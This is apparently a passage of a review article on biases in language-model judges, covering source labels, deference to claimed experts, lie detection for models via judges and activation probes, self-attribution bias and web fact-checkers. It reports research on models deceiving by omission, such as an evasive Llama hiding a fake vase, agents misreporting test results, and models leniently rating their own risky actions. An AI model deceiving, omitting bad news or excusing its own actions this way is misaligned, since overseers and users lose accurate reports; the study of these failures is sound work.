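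Plausible explanations affected open-source judges more than proprietary ones. When wrong answers came with an explanation, the open-source judges' rejection rate fell by about 20 points. The rate fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary judges and rose for the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. However, explanations did mislead GPT-5.6 Luna on a second set of images.

Reasoning before the verdict can also help a small model. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested Qwen 3 4B with and without its thinking mode on 1,000 comparisons that contained distractions such as a claimed majority opinion. Its scores were 83–91% without thinking and 91–94% with it, excluding the length test, which remained difficult.

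Old biases can also reappear in newer judges. Typed decision models give a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text, and at the median they cost 37 times less than the 2026 language models in the comparison. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of them and found that the order of the answers biased all eight, changing 8 to 24 verdicts per 100.

The probabilities do show which verdicts the cues are most likely to reverse. Excluding emotional tone and citations on the better answer, the cues reversed 30% of the verdicts that these models had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. Those two cues reversed even confident verdicts, so a high probability does not guarantee that a judge has ignored an answer's style.

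## Tests that change only the stated source

Rewording a claim in another dialect or a more confident tone can change its content by accident. Experimenters avoid this by keeping the text the same and changing only the line that names its source. They can credit the same words to an expert, a friend, a person from France, a language model or nobody. Psychologists led by Carl Hovland used this design on people in the early 1950s. How much people's beliefs changed depended on how expert the speaker was said to be, as Tang and Lin (2026) recount in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*.

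The results are harder to interpret than those for dialect, because a cardiologist's opinion about a heart scan is worth more than a stranger's. A shift toward the expert may be good judgment.

### Nationality and authorship

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) is the largest test of source labels. Four models, all since superseded, each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 contested topics, such as vaccine mandates and Taiwan's sovereignty. All four then rated their agreement with all 4,800 statements from 0 to 1 under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source. The others attributed the statement to a person of unstated nationality, a person from France, China or the US, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models.

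Without a label, average agreement was mostly above 90%. The table shows how far two of the labels moved it, in percentage points.

| Judge | "An LLM", all topics | "A person from China", international politics |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | −0.53 | −24.43 |
| Grok 2 | −0.34 | −14.22 |
| Mistral Large | −0.85 | −4.51 (not significant) |
| o3-mini | +0.60 | −2.64 |

Ratings hardly depended on whether the stated author was a person or a model, and the label "a person" moved them by less than one point. The author's stated nationality had a much larger effect, though mainly on certain topics. Across all 24 topics, the Chinese label lowered DeepSeek R1's agreement by 6.18 points, the largest drop among the four models. The label had no visible effect on environmental topics, and it raised DeepSeek's agreement by about a point on the war in Gaza.

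Based on the models' explanations, Germani and Spitale think the models treat people as likely to share their government's position and mark down statements that depart from it. DeepSeek rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 rated a case for universal public healthcare 95% without a nationality and 0% with the label "a person from the USA". A person might well find such statements more credible, since somebody who contradicts their own government often has little to gain by it.

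If that explanation is right, the models were partly judging whether the statement fitted its supposed author. The ratings show that adding a nationality can move a judge's rating of identical words from 95% to 0%. But the prompt asked for agreement with opinions about policy, so the ratings can't show whether the label would change a verdict on a checkable fact.

### Experts, friends and other models

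Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, tested four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, on yes-or-no questions with an answer key. There were 300 questions each on reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgment. The prompt added a line such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO", which attributed the answer to a group of one to nine experts, friends or other language models. The group's answer was randomly chosen to be right or wrong.

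The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when a group of nine had given it.

| Questions | Nine experts | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends had about the same influence as language models. With no group, the four models got 10–12% of the reading questions wrong. Nine misguided language models raised the error rate by about 5 percentage points, and nine misguided experts raised it by about 25.

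*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) found the same gradient when wrong hints on medical questions were credited to people with different levels of expertise. Three small models followed the hints more often the greater the person's authority, and step-by-step reasoning only partly undid the effect.

Bajaj and Tiganj also presented models with opposite answers from one human and one language model. The tested models changed their own answers on only 4–13% of questions. When they did, they adopted an expert's answer 81–95% of the time. They adopted a friend's answer only 28–40% of the time, and more often adopted the language model's. The tested models favoured the human only when the human was an expert.

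### Stated and revealed trust

Some models have preferred algorithms to human experts, at least when they could see a track record. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) reports two tests of eight models, run in mid-2024. The first measured what economists call stated preferences. The models rated from 1 to 100 how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, from estimating air traffic to recommending music. All eight gave the expert the higher rating on average, by between 5 and 31 points.

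The second test measured revealed preference, meaning what the models actually chose. Each model saw ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the real outcomes. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The model then had to bet $100 on which would get the next case right. The expert was the better predictor in half of the trials, so a sensible bettor would have backed each about equally often. The models instead backed the algorithm in about 70% of their bets on students' performance and on reoffending. For heart disease, they backed the algorithm 52.8% of the time and the cardiologist 34.6%, and otherwise expressed no preference. When Bo and colleagues relabelled both predictors as algorithms, the imbalance mostly disappeared, so the labels had probably caused it.

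The two kinds of trust can differ because the tests call for different things. A model that rates a source without seeing a track record can draw on general opinion, and models are trained on a lot of human writing that distrusts algorithms. Their ratings tended to favour experts most on the tasks where people's ratings had. To bet, a model has to count the correct predictions in two lists. If it counts badly, it may rely instead on the word "algorithm" in a prompt full of numbers. This is conjecture, but it fits the finding that the larger model in each family usually picked the better predictor more often.

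Most of the discrepancy had disappeared when Bo and colleagues repeated the tests in January 2026 on six models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families. The models usually bet on the better predictor, and their remaining lean toward algorithms fell just short of significance. Five of the six showed no significant gap between their average ratings, and the sixth, GPT-5, rated algorithms higher. The ratings now leaned toward algorithms slightly more than the bets did. Finding out how a judge will treat a source still requires observing its verdicts, because asking the judge whom it trusts gave the wrong answer for most of the 2024 models.

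The betting results are compatible with those of Bajaj and Tiganj, whose tests gave models no track record to judge by and used other chatbots as the machine sources. The 2024 models also rated "an LLM agent" as less trustworthy than "an algorithm", so the word used for a machine also affects how much models trust it.

### Labels that change verdicts without appearing in the reasons

Many developers have a judge explain its verdict, and reading the explanations seems like an easy way to check for bias. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. Six judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, chose the better of two texts and gave a brief reason. Each text came with a line describing its author or date, and the researchers then swapped the two lines. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories.

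The table gives the results for Llama 3 70B. The shift is how many percentage points more often the model chose a text when it had the first label than when it had the second.

| Labels compared | Shift, factual answers | Reasons mentioning the label | Shift, stories | Reasons mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written in 2025 or in 1950 | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Educated or uneducated author | 36 | 7% | 46 | 5.5% |
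| Old or young author | 7 | 7.5% | 15 | 0% |
| Human or language model | 6 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Black or white author | 5 | 0% | 8 | 0% |
| Male or female author | −4 | 0% | −2 | 0% |

With 100 pairs, a shift of about five points could be chance. Across the six judges, gender and ethnicity had only small and inconsistent effects, while date and education often had large ones. The small effects for ethnicity don't rule out ethnic bias, because a judge that passes a test with explicit labels could still fail one with dialect, as GPT-4 did in the study by Hofmann and colleagues.

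A date can also be fair evidence, since a 1950 answer about genetics is probably out of date. That wouldn't explain why Claude 3 Haiku's preference for stories from 2025 reached 71 points, and none of Claude's reasons mentioned the date.

Stated reasons can also make a bias look larger than it is. The author's ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3-235B's reasons on factual answers, but swapping the labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. An auditor who relied on the reasons would have missed Claude's bias and overestimated Qwen's. Swapping the labels and comparing the verdicts would have avoided both errors.

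Marioriyad and colleagues also ranked the sources. On factual answers, GPT-4o chose a text 18 points more often when its stated author was an expert than when the source was unknown, compared with 7 points more often for a human author and 4 for a language model. The evidence for ranking experts first comes only from GPT-4o, but an older result supports ranking humans above language models. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper, found that models credited their answers more often to documents labelled as human-written, even when a language model had written the documents. The friends in the experiment by Bajaj and Tiganj are an exception, perhaps because "friend" suggests someone without special knowledge.

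### Judges that could check for themselves

An expert label should matter least when the judge can find the answer itself. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task, such as moving records into a new database. The judges could use tools to open the database or run tests. The researchers added a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached a verdict, always the opposite of the judge's verdict without the note. Automatic checks established whether the agent had completed the task.

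The false note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, notes attributed to a domain expert had the largest effect and notes attributed to an earlier model judge had the smallest, matching the ranking above. Notes with a named source but no claim had no more effect than filler text of the same length.

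In one case the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived, then failed the work because the expert had failed it. A panel of three models, including one of the two Claude judges, compared the judges' records with and without the note. It classed 67–75% of the Claude judges' harmful reversals as this kind of deference. A full record of a judge's work can therefore reveal a bias that doesn't show in a one-line reason.

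These are clear cases of bias, because the judge had already found better evidence than the expert's word. The note led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reverse 18% of its correct verdicts, but also 30% of its wrong ones. About a third of the helpful reversals came from better investigation, such as running a check the judge had skipped before.

### When deferring to an expert is reasonable

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on one kind of yes-or-no question, and a doctor who is also right 90% of the time disagrees with it. If their errors are independent, each is equally likely to be right. If the doctor is instead right 95% of the time, the model's answer has only a 32% chance of being correct, and the model should defer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, use this sort of Bayesian calculation as an ideal when assessing deference. They judge the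 model by what it could have known at the time, whether or not the source turned out to be right.

By that standard, following nine mistaken experts isn't necessarily a bias. The experts in the experiment by Bajaj and Tiganj were right only half of the time, but the prompt didn't reveal this, and nine real experts who agreed would deserve a lot of weight. The result is better read as a measure of how much a false label can sway a model. Anyone can type "I asked nine experts", so a judge that reads text from strangers has reason to give the phrase much less weight than actual experts.

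Tang and Lin worked out when giving way raises accuracy. In their experiment a model answered a yes-or-no question about a medical, scientific or legal text, then learned that another assistant disagreed. Let *a* be the share of the model's first answers that were right, *b* the share of wrong answers it then changed, and *h* the share of right answers it changed:

> change in accuracy = (1 − a) × b − a × h

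Giving way to disagreement makes a model more accurate only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the share of its initial answers that are right, b is the share of wrong answers it changes, and h is the share of right answers it changes. In one test, GPT-4o mini started with 91.8% of its answers right. When an assistant described as a specialist argued for the opposite answer, GPT-4o mini changed 70.0% of its wrong answers and 27.7% of its right ones. Its accuracy fell by 19.7 percentage points, because corrections added 5.7 points and new errors removed 25.4. To break even, it would have had to change wrong answers at about 11 times the rate of right ones, but the actual ratio was 2.5. Of the models tested, only Claude Opus 4.8 exceeded its break-even ratio when a specialist disagreed without giving an argument.

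This design is harsher than most real settings because the specialist disagreed with the model every time, and so was wrong whenever the model was right. A competent specialist is more likely to disagree when the model is wrong than when it is right. In the example of the model and the doctor who are each right 90% of the time, the model is right in only half of the cases where they disagree, so the break-even ratio is 1 instead of 9.

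The source label had a smaller effect than the disagreement. Three older models changed their answers 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points more often when a two-sentence argument was attributed to a specialist rather than an anonymous assistant. For four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the average increase was 2.0 points.

A sensible judge would defer in proportion to the source's reliability, and models do so to some extent. Shapira and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models adopted a false answer more often as the source's stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%. But wording can matter as much as information. In Tang and Lin's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 7.8% of its answers, but only 1.4% when the prompt added that the specialist "may be wrong", which is true of every specialist. Models also do badly when they aren't told how reliable a source is. *Hearsay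 or Fact?* (2026) cites a large test in which models distinguished reliable sources from unreliable ones little better than chance and gave popularity about twice as much weight as reliability.

A judge can also defer too little. Shapira and colleagues had trustworthy-sounding sources, such as experts and textbooks, contradict models' answers, and made the source right half of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the source's answer 98% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so 27% of the time. When a user made an unsupported suggestion, Sonnet adopted it 78% of the time and Opus 21%. Opus would look like a much better judge on a test that used only mistaken experts, but its resistance also led it to reject many correct answers from sources.

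## Models judging whether other models are lying

Model judges also assess claims made by other models, such as a coding agent's report that its program works. In most lie-detection tests on people, the researchers know who lied because they told some participants to lie. They can instruct a model to lie too, but its false answer is a lie only if the model "knows" better. A chatbot that gives the wrong year for a battle may have learned the wrong year.

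### What a model's lie is

A model lies when it states something it believes to be false. Researchers borrowed this definition from philosophical work on human lying, and applying it requires deciding what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use a practical test in which a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having one helps predict its behaviour.

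Researchers usually apply the definition by comparing a model's answers in two situations. Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies, includes replies from models instructed to deceive. As *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) explains, such a reply counts as a lie if it is wrong about a statement that the model otherwise gets right. This rule is meant to exclude honest mistakes. A judge that has only an answer key can't apply the rule, so it will treat a mistaken model and a lying one alike.

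Lying and deception overlap but aren't the same. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve something. A model could do that using only true sentences, by leaving out an important fact. It can also state a known falsehood without trying to mislead anyone, for instance in a short story.

### What a trustworthy label would need

Calculating a judge's d′ or c requires knowing which replies were honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have enough reliable examples of strategic deception, and describe several cases in which the obvious label may be wrong.

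Reliably labeling a statement as a lie requires evidence of what the model believed when it made the statement. Smith and colleagues told Gemini, Google's model, that it was Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning, but not when the prompt told it to pretend. The researchers think that simply telling Gemini it was Qwen had changed what it believed. If so, its claim was a mistake rather than a lie, even though Gemini normally identifies itself correctly.

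To be lying, a model must also believe the situation is real. One prompt in MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. MASK's rules count this reply as dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

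Finally, there should be evidence that the model was trying to mislead someone. In an early version of one Liars' Bench test, users claimed that the right answer to a multiple-choice question would help them do harm. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then said it had done so deliberately, which suggests it wasn't trying to deceive the user.

Smith and colleagues compare some model behaviour to a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. The owner thinks the dog needs to go out, but the dog may just have learned that whining opens the door. An experimenter can check whether the dog is acting strategically by changing what the owner seems to believe and watching whether the dog adapts. With a model, the experimenter can rerun the conversation with one detail changed, such as whether the user already knows the truth.

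*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports new evidence that models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be contradicting. The paper also reports wrong labels in the Liars' Bench test about harmful requests.

A model's actions are better evidence of whether it is lying. If an agent reads a log of failed tests and then reports that every test passed, its report contradicts what it just read. A written plan to mislead the user is also good evidence in current models, but researchers who relied only on such plans would label every lie without one as honest.

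Faulty labels can give a bad judge a high score. On MASK, a judge would score lower for recognising role-play and higher for calling every false sentence a lie.

### How a judge can miss an omission

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, avoided part of this problem by supplying the relevant facts. They used DolusChat, a set of scenarios in which the prompt contains sensitive information, often bad news, and someone asks a related question. GPT-4o judged the replies and saw the same prompt as the model that wrote them, so it could compare each reply with the information that model had.

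GPT-4o judged 200 replies from each of three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using two prompts for comparison. The versions were the original, one partway through further training, and one at the end of that training, which had partly rewarded lies. The older, two-way prompt allowed only "deceptive" or "truthful". The three-way prompt added "ambiguous" and defined a deceptive reply as one that tries to make the reader believe something the context doesn't support, including by leaving out important details. A person then labelled every reply that received different verdicts under the two prompts, without seeing either verdict.

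| Version of the model | Called deceptive, two-way | Called deceptive, three-way | Disagreements | Person sided with two-way | Person sided with three-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.5% | 30.0% | 27 | 10 | 15 |
| Partway through training | 39.0% | 47.0% | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| Fully trained | 57.5% | 74.0% | 33 | 5 | 28 |

The fully trained model often evaded the question by playing down a problem or changing the subject. When the prompts led to different verdicts on its replies, the person sided with the three-way prompt in 28 of 33 cases. The percentages imply that the three-way prompt gave the verdict "deceptive" in all 33. The "ambiguous" option was therefore not used in these cases, and the stricter definition probably caused the disagreements.

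In one case, a museum's AI system had information that a prized Ming vase was probably fake. The curator asked whether the collection was ready for a gala. The model replied that preparations were going smoothly and praised a newly acquired desk. A judge that looks only for false sentences will find little wrong with the reply, which never mentions the vase. To catch the deception, the judge has to start from the bad news in the prompt and work out what the curator would believe after reading the reply.

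The stricter prompt also leads to false accusations. In another scenario, an AI system had information that a delivery route carried a 35% risk of meeting militant checkpoints. Its reply described the risk as "extremely high" but left out the figure, and GPT-4o judged the reply deceptive. The person disagreed because the reply had disclosed the danger.

Such errors seem to have been more common with the original model. The three-way prompt classed 18 of that model's replies as deceptive when the two-way prompt did not, but the person found only nine deceptive replies among all 27 disagreements. At least half of those 18 classifications were therefore wrong by the person's standard. Across the original and partly trained models, the person agreed with the three-way prompt 27 times and the two-way prompt 19 times, a difference that could be due to chance. The three-way prompt's advantage is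 clear only for the model that had learned to be evasive.

These results depend on one person's labels and one outdated judge model. Nobody checked the replies where the two prompts agreed, so the comparison can't show how many lies both missed, and it gives no d′ or c.

A follow-up question might expose an omission. Smith and colleagues suggest questioning a model afterwards and checking its answers for known falsehoods. If the curator asks whether the vase is genuine, the model has to disclose the problem, refuse to answer or say something false.

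### Detectors that use internal activations

GPT-4o judged these replies from their text. Many lie detectors for models instead use activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Such a detector is usually a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations from known truths and lies. Probes require access to the speaking model's internals, and they are not model judges in the sense used so far. But a probe can also have a credibility bias if it responds to an irrelevant feature that happened to accompany lies in its training data.

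von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such features in September 2026. All of the detectors they tested were probes, so the results don't show how a judge that works from text would do. They collected 8,916 replies from three models playing either a helpful assistant or one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician. The assistant might say that the Moon landing was real, and the conspiracy theorist that the government had filmed it on a set.

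In one role-play test, each reply followed the prompt that had produced it. A probe could do well there by recognising the character's prompt, without detecting anything about truth. The researchers therefore ran a second test with both replies placed after the character's prompt. Three further tests separated truth from other features:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the conversation rewarded false answers, which made a false answer more probable than a true one.
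- **Character's belief:** the prompt stated that a character privately held a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 is 13, but left the model free to disagree.
- **Obedience:** the prompt demanded an answer in square brackets, and the probe compared a correct sum in the wrong brackets, "(13)", with a wrong sum in the right ones, "[11]".

The table gives each probe's AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B, which here is the chance that the probe rates a true answer as more honest than a false one. A score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rate false answers as more honest. The first five rows cover five of the nine earlier probes in the results, and the last row is a probe that von Klinski and colleagues built.

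| What the probe was trained on | Role-play, own prompts | Role-play, same prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| DolusChat replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
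| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The new probe's mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The score of the "Did you lie?" probe from Cooney and colleagues fell from 0.901 to 0.328 when both replies followed the same prompt. The DolusChat probe's score hardly changed, perhaps because its training pairs also shared a prompt.

The definition of a lie determines whether a low score on role-play is a failure. von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because a false claim can harm a user whatever character the model is playing. Smith and colleagues prefer a definition under which a model playing a conspiracy theorist may not be deceiving anyone, so a probe that scores 0.328 might be tracking what the character believes.

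The obedience test result is harder to explain away, since brackets have nothing to do with arithmetic. Eight of the nine earlier probes scored below 0.5, so they tended to rate the wrong sum in the right brackets as more honest, which is a credibility bias. The ninth scored 0.956 but ranked answers backwards in the first role-play test, where it scored 0.196.

The failures varied by model. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on likelihood, character's belief and obedience, but only 0.171 on role-play with a shared prompt, so something other than those three features must have caused the low score.

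The new probe's training data included questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer, so obeying the prompt no longer always meant telling the truth. The probe averaged at least 0.900 on role-play for all three models. Its near-perfect scores on the other tests are less impressive, because the researchers had designed its training data to remove the cues involved in those tests.

Probes also detect omissions poorly. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared truthful and deceptive replies to the same DolusChat prompts. Their probes scored 0.90 to 1.00 when a prompt told the model to deceive, but only 0.53 to 0.72 when the model deceived unprompted. The labels may partly explain the lower scores, since they came from another model judge, GPT-4o mini. Some replies it classed as deceptive disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful versions did.

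### Rating one's own actions

Coding agents often review their own work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues found in *Self-Attribution Bias* (March 2026) that this makes them more lenient judges. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate an action as more correct or less risky when the conversation presents the action as its own.

The researchers kept the action fixed and changed where it appeared. In the comparison condition, a user showed the model a piece of code in a new conversation and asked for a rating. In another condition, the same code appeared as the model's own earlier message before the user asked for a rating. The researchers also had models write code and rate it within a single reply. They tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, all of which are now dated.

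For fixes to software bugs, automatic tests established which ones worked. AUROC in this case is the chance that a working fix gets a higher rating than a broken one. If the ratings fit the bell curves of signal detection theory, it converts to d′:

> d′ = √2 × z(AUROC)

| How GPT-5 saw its own code | AUROC | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| In a new conversation, from a user | 0.99 | 3.3 |
| As its own earlier message | 0.92 | 2.0 |
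| In the same reply as the rating | 0.89 | 1.7 |

Ratings rose more for broken code than for working code, so GPT-5 became both more lenient and worse at telling the two apart. Adjusting its threshold would not fully fix the problem.

The bias was strongest when the model had produced the action itself. Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC stayed at 0.99 when the conversation presented GPT-5's code as Claude's own. A developer who tests a judge on a fixed set of other models' work could therefore miss the bias. However, models also gave lower risk ratings to some computer actions that appeared as their own but that they had not generated.

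In one test, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure code when the conversation presented the code as the model's own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

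Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. Ratings usually stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. However, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that such labels bias judges. The results may differ because the studies used different tasks or models.

Khullar and colleagues compare the effect to people's commitment to their past choices, but they didn't establish what causes it in models. Most of their tests were short, and only the bug fixes had an objective measure of quality. The other tests show that ratings of the same action changed, but not which rating was more accurate.

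### Preference for one's own style

Earlier research found that models tend to prefer their own writing. Khullar and colleagues cite work from 2024 that linked this preference to familiarity, since a model gives higher scores to text it finds predictable, including its own. This self-preference depends on the text's content, while self-attribution bias appears when the same text is moved to a different place in the conversation.

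Self-preference is difficult to measure because a model that ranks its own answers first may have written the best ones. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge favours its own inferior answer with how often it favours a similarly bad answer from another model. Suppose a judge wrongly prefers its own bad answers 40% of the time and the other model's 35%. Only the five-point difference is evidence of self-preference, and the rest is ordinary error.

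In the raw scores from *Self- and Other-Labels*, GPT-5.5 rated its own work 0.86 points higher than other models' work, and Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences.

In medicine, however, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that self-preference persisted. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked the same answer, even after the researchers adjusted for answer order and how generously each judge scored. Judges favoured answers from related models by about the same amount. Revealing the source of each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the source does little to prevent it.

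Style may not fully explain the medical result. A model that wrongly believes a drug is safe will recommend it, then rank that recommendation highly for the same reason. That error would come from faulty medical knowledge rather than a credibility bias. Whether the cause is style or faulty knowledge, moving the model's answer into a new conversation would not fix the problem, even if it removed the leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured.

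## Model fact-checkers in tests and in use

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers gave the judge everything it needed to reach a verdict. A model fact-checker has to find its own evidence, usually by searching the web, so its verdict can depend on irrelevant features of both the claim and the sources it finds.

### How a model fact-checker works

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, describe a fact-checker that they ran on the social network X from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote Community Notes, which are short corrections with sources. X shows a note under a post once enough raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The system worked in four steps, and a credibility cue could enter at any of them:

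1. Pick out the claim. The program gathered the post's text, date and images, along with any post it quoted or answered. If the writer was being sarcastic, or used a dialect the model handles badly, the model might check something the writer never meant.
2. Retrieve evidence. Grok 4 Fast searched the web and X. The wording of a post can influence the search terms, and so the pages found. This step also took in information about the post's author and readers' reactions, which helped the system recognise satire but could let the author's reputation affect the verdict.
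3. Weigh the evidence. GPT-5 mini read the results and decided whether the post needed a note. It turned down 29.0% of posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone, and 6.9% for lack of evidence. A source's name or style could count for too much here.
4. Give a verdict. GPT-5 mini wrote the note, and automatic checks tested its links, length and tone. A model that leans toward calling claims false would write too many notes.

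Later steps may not correct an early mistake. If a search for an oddly worded claim finds only weak pages, a model that weighs those pages sensibly can still reach the wrong verdict.

### What evidence models find convincing

The first large experiment on the third step is now history, since all its models are obsolete. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web pages that gave opposite answers to disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. A model read one passage for each side, in both orders, and answered yes or no using only those passages. The measure was a passage's win rate:

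> win rate = (comparisons in which the model gave the passage's answer) / (all comparisons involving the passage)

For every model except GPT-4, a passage's win rate rose strongly with its similarity to the question. Reading level made no difference. Wan and colleagues then had a model edit the passages, and compared each edit with the neutral addition "Thanks for reading!" Adding scientific references or a more objective tone did not raise the win rate, and some style changes lowered it. Adding an opening sentence stating that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially.

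That sentence contains no evidence, so its effect is a bias. But the questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether the bias made the models less accurate. The finding about references may also be out of date, because invented studies misled even Claude Opus 4.6 when Yin and colleagues added them to false answers, although those were short answers rather than web pages.

Repetition can also make a source more convincing to a model. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models, all now dated, pairs of equally plausible tables that disagreed about a fictional person, building or event. The models generally favoured governments over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. But when the researchers showed a social media user's table twice, all 13 models preferred it to the government's. The repetition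 raised the probability of the user's answer by about 30 percentage points on average.

The models responded more to repeated text than to agreement between sources. When Schuster and colleagues credited a single table to two users, so that two sources agreed, the average shift was only about 6 points. People also find repeated statements more believable, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. This is a practical risk for a fact-checker because a search can easily return five copies of the same press release.

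A newer benchmark makes it possible to test whether the evidence that persuades models is good evidence. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), a model estimates the probability *p* that a hypothesis is true, for example that a drug reduces a gene's activity. It sees earlier findings one at a time, and direct experimental evidence supplies the right answer. The benchmark measures how much each finding moves the model:

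> weight of evidence = log [ p after / (1 − p after) ] − log [ p before / (1 − p before) ]

A finding that raises the estimate from 50% to 80% has a weight of about 1.39, and so does one that raises it from 80% to 94%, because both quadruple the odds. The weight therefore measures the strength of a finding separately from the model's earlier estimate.

Models also cite relevant pages that don't support their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic, but the pages supported the facts attributed to them only 39–77% of the time. This rate fell as models searched more. GPT-5.4's citations supported its claims 79% of the time with two tool calls (searches or similar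 actions) and 17% of the time with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 80% to 58%.

These rates may be somewhat too low. A model judge did the grading, and Onweller and colleagues treated each citation as covering all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, some of which may not have come from that source. Even so, a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that a model's claim is right.

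### How models rate news outlets

A fact-checker that finds conflicting reports may have to decide which outlet to trust. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) tested nine widely used models and found that they could rate the credibility of most outlets.

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) make the fullest comparison with expert ratings. Six models, including Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, read the homepages of 2,286 English-language outlets and classified each as reliable or unreliable. The researchers compared these answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites on criteria such as accuracy and openness about ownership.

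The models identified 85–97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable, but some also wrongly rejected many reliable ones (32% for GPT-4o mini and 35% for Llama 4 Maverick). If "reliable" is treated as equivalent to "truthful", Llama's criterion was between 0.3 and 0.75, which indicates a clear bias toward distrust.

Models also wrongly rejected reliable outlets more often when the outlets leaned right, and tended to overrate centrist and left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suggest that the models associate right-wing language with misinformation because the two often occur together in training text.

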